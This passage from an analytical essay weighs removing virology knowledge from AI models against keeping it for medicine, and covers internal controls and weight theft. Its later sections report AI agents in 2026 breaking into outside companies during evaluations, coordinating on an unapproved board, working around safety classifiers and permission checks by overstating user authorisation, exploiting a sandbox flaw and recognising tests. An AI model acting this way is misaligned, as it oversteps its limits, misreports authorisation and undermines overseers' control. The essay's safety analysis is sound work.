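These are failures of protection against human misuse. A misaligned system is a different problem because most of the restrictions apply to customers, and the system may be working for the developer. Anthropic says the extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 target misuse by bad actors. It also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, for testing. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Mythos 5 and was using it heavily in-house to write software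 and automate engineering.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. The company's controls on internal use include monitoring, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), human review of code, and blocking classifiers. These measures might catch a system that wrote openly about pathogens, but they protect only computers that the company controls.

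A copy of the weights running on someone else's computers would have none of these controls. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A system that copied itself to outside computers would also run without the classifiers. Removing knowledge from the weights affects every copy made afterwards, wherever it runs, until that copy relearns what was removed.

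In the route model's first example, complete removal saved about 42 million expected lives. If four-fifths of the biological attempts began inside the developer or on stolen computers (a share that is also invented), classifiers on public products would save at most about 8 million expected lives, even if they stopped every other biological attempt.

### Medicine, biodefence and separate versions

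The main argument for keeping the knowledge is that doctors and scientists need it. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* quotes Anthropic as saying that the information behind a biological weapon could also lead to a vaccine or a cure. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs.

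Some of the work is directly defensive. In the crop-disease exercise, two-person teams with Mythos 5 produced in 16 hours what expert graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If a model could speed up the response to a human pandemic as much, deleting its virology knowledge might lead to more deaths. This could be true even in the case the severity argument is about, if a misaligned system released a pathogen it had obtained some other way.

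Whether the benefit of removing the knowledge outweighs the medical harm depends heavily on how likely a misaligned system is to attempt a takeover. At the 10% probability used in the first example, few medical losses would be as large as the number of lives saved. At 0.1%, removal saves only an expected 420,000 lives, and a slower pandemic response that added 3% to COVID-19's death toll of nearly 15 million would cancel that benefit.

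This comparison assumes that nobody would have a model with the knowledge. Developers could instead keep a full version for approved researchers, as the Center for AI Safety proposed. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Wybitul considers this option robust, because the general model would not contain the forbidden knowledge, but impractical, because a developer might have to train and maintain dozens of models for different kinds of sensitive material. He prefers a single model that gives restricted answers only to users who have proved their identity or qualifications.

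That objection is weaker if the only aim is to limit mass deaths, because a developer would need two versions, or perhaps three, instead of dozens. Shilov's method stores a subject in weights that the developer can later delete. It could in principle produce both versions from a single training run, although he has tested it only on small models. Wybitul also estimates that only 0.85% of requests to Claude concern pathogens. He uses the figure to show that identity checks would inconvenience few people, but it also suggests that few customers would miss the knowledge, though some of them may be doing the most valuable work.

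A company that offered one model with weapons knowledge and another without it would need to vet users, which some companies already do. Anthropic, for example, vets life scientists before loosening their restrictions. It could serve approved users from one set of weights and everyone else from another, instead of putting different classifiers in front of the same model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar idea, a smaller model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for weapons. It warns that several specialised models would cost more to maintain, and that nobody knows how well this approach would prevent a model from reconstructing the missing knowledge.

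The developer's most important choice for limiting harm from a misaligned system is which version to use internally. Writing software and running engineering experiments don't require knowledge of virology, so a company could do most of its internal work with the version that lacks it. The company could then run the full version in few places, for short tasks and under closer monitoring. The full version might still be misaligned, but it would have fewer chances to act on its own. A company that gave its own engineers the full version and sold the restricted one would mainly be guarding against misuse by customers.

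Wybitul also sketches a model whose virology knowledge is stored in a separate module that activates when a question requires it. An external program detects the activation and stops the model if the user isn't authorised. An outsider who blocked the module to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. But a misaligned system running on its own servers could use the module without being monitored, so this design would protect less than a model that never had the knowledge.

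A RAND report from August 2026 proposes similar tiers for biological data. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that only legitimate scientists should have access to the datasets most open to misuse. Restricting public data could slow research, but it would also help limit the harm a misaligned model could do, because a model whose virology knowledge had been removed couldn't look up unpublished data. The restrictions would do little about the decades of papers already in libraries and online.

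### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Whether any of this protects people also depends on how AI systems behave when they escape control, and the first serious cases came in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

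On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. A run can contain several such actions, so at most 16% of runs included one.

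Anthropic also found smaller cases in everyday use, where Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks inside the company, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. During outside testing, the model also used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't meant to reach, which Anthropic judged to be a low-severity incident. After the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations, however, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

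The agents in the reported break-ins acted entirely through computers, and none reportedly used biology or chemistry. People initiated the biological cases on record from the same year. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes one of the five cases, a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. The work might have produced better vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models. Google also reported that a person had asked its Gemini model for instructions on making biological weapons, according to Capital FM.

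So far, unauthorised action by AI systems has been digital, and removing weapons knowledge would not have changed any of these incidents. This doesn't count against the severity argument, because that argument is about deaths and none of these incidents is reported to have killed anyone.

The incidents are poor evidence about which route a system would choose if it wanted power. Mythos 5 had both virology and hacking skills and used the hacking skills in the breaches, but its evaluators had given it a hacking task and the tools for it. An agent with no laboratory and no reason to harm anyone would have had no use for a pathogen. The incidents also don't show whether a model stripped of its biological knowledge would turn to another route, because none of the models had lost that knowledge.

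None of these incidents was a known bid for takeover. METR's account of the agents at Hugging Face suggests they were interested in a test score. Anthropic found no overtly malicious acts or long-term deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but it says the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which may make it harder to monitor. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says this later model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries people have set, in tests that include scenarios modelled on real incidents. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if a model can recognise them, and Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 did so at significant rates.

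The break-ins are better evidence of how long removal would stay effective. The filtering experiments suggested that removal would help most while the developer still controlled what a system could read. At Hugging Face, agents that should have been isolated reached one another and an outside company. A filtered system with the same access could have looked up the missing information.

Removal also helps more if people respond quickly. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. A system might not be able to make a weapon from scratch in nine days, but it would have plenty of time to read about one.
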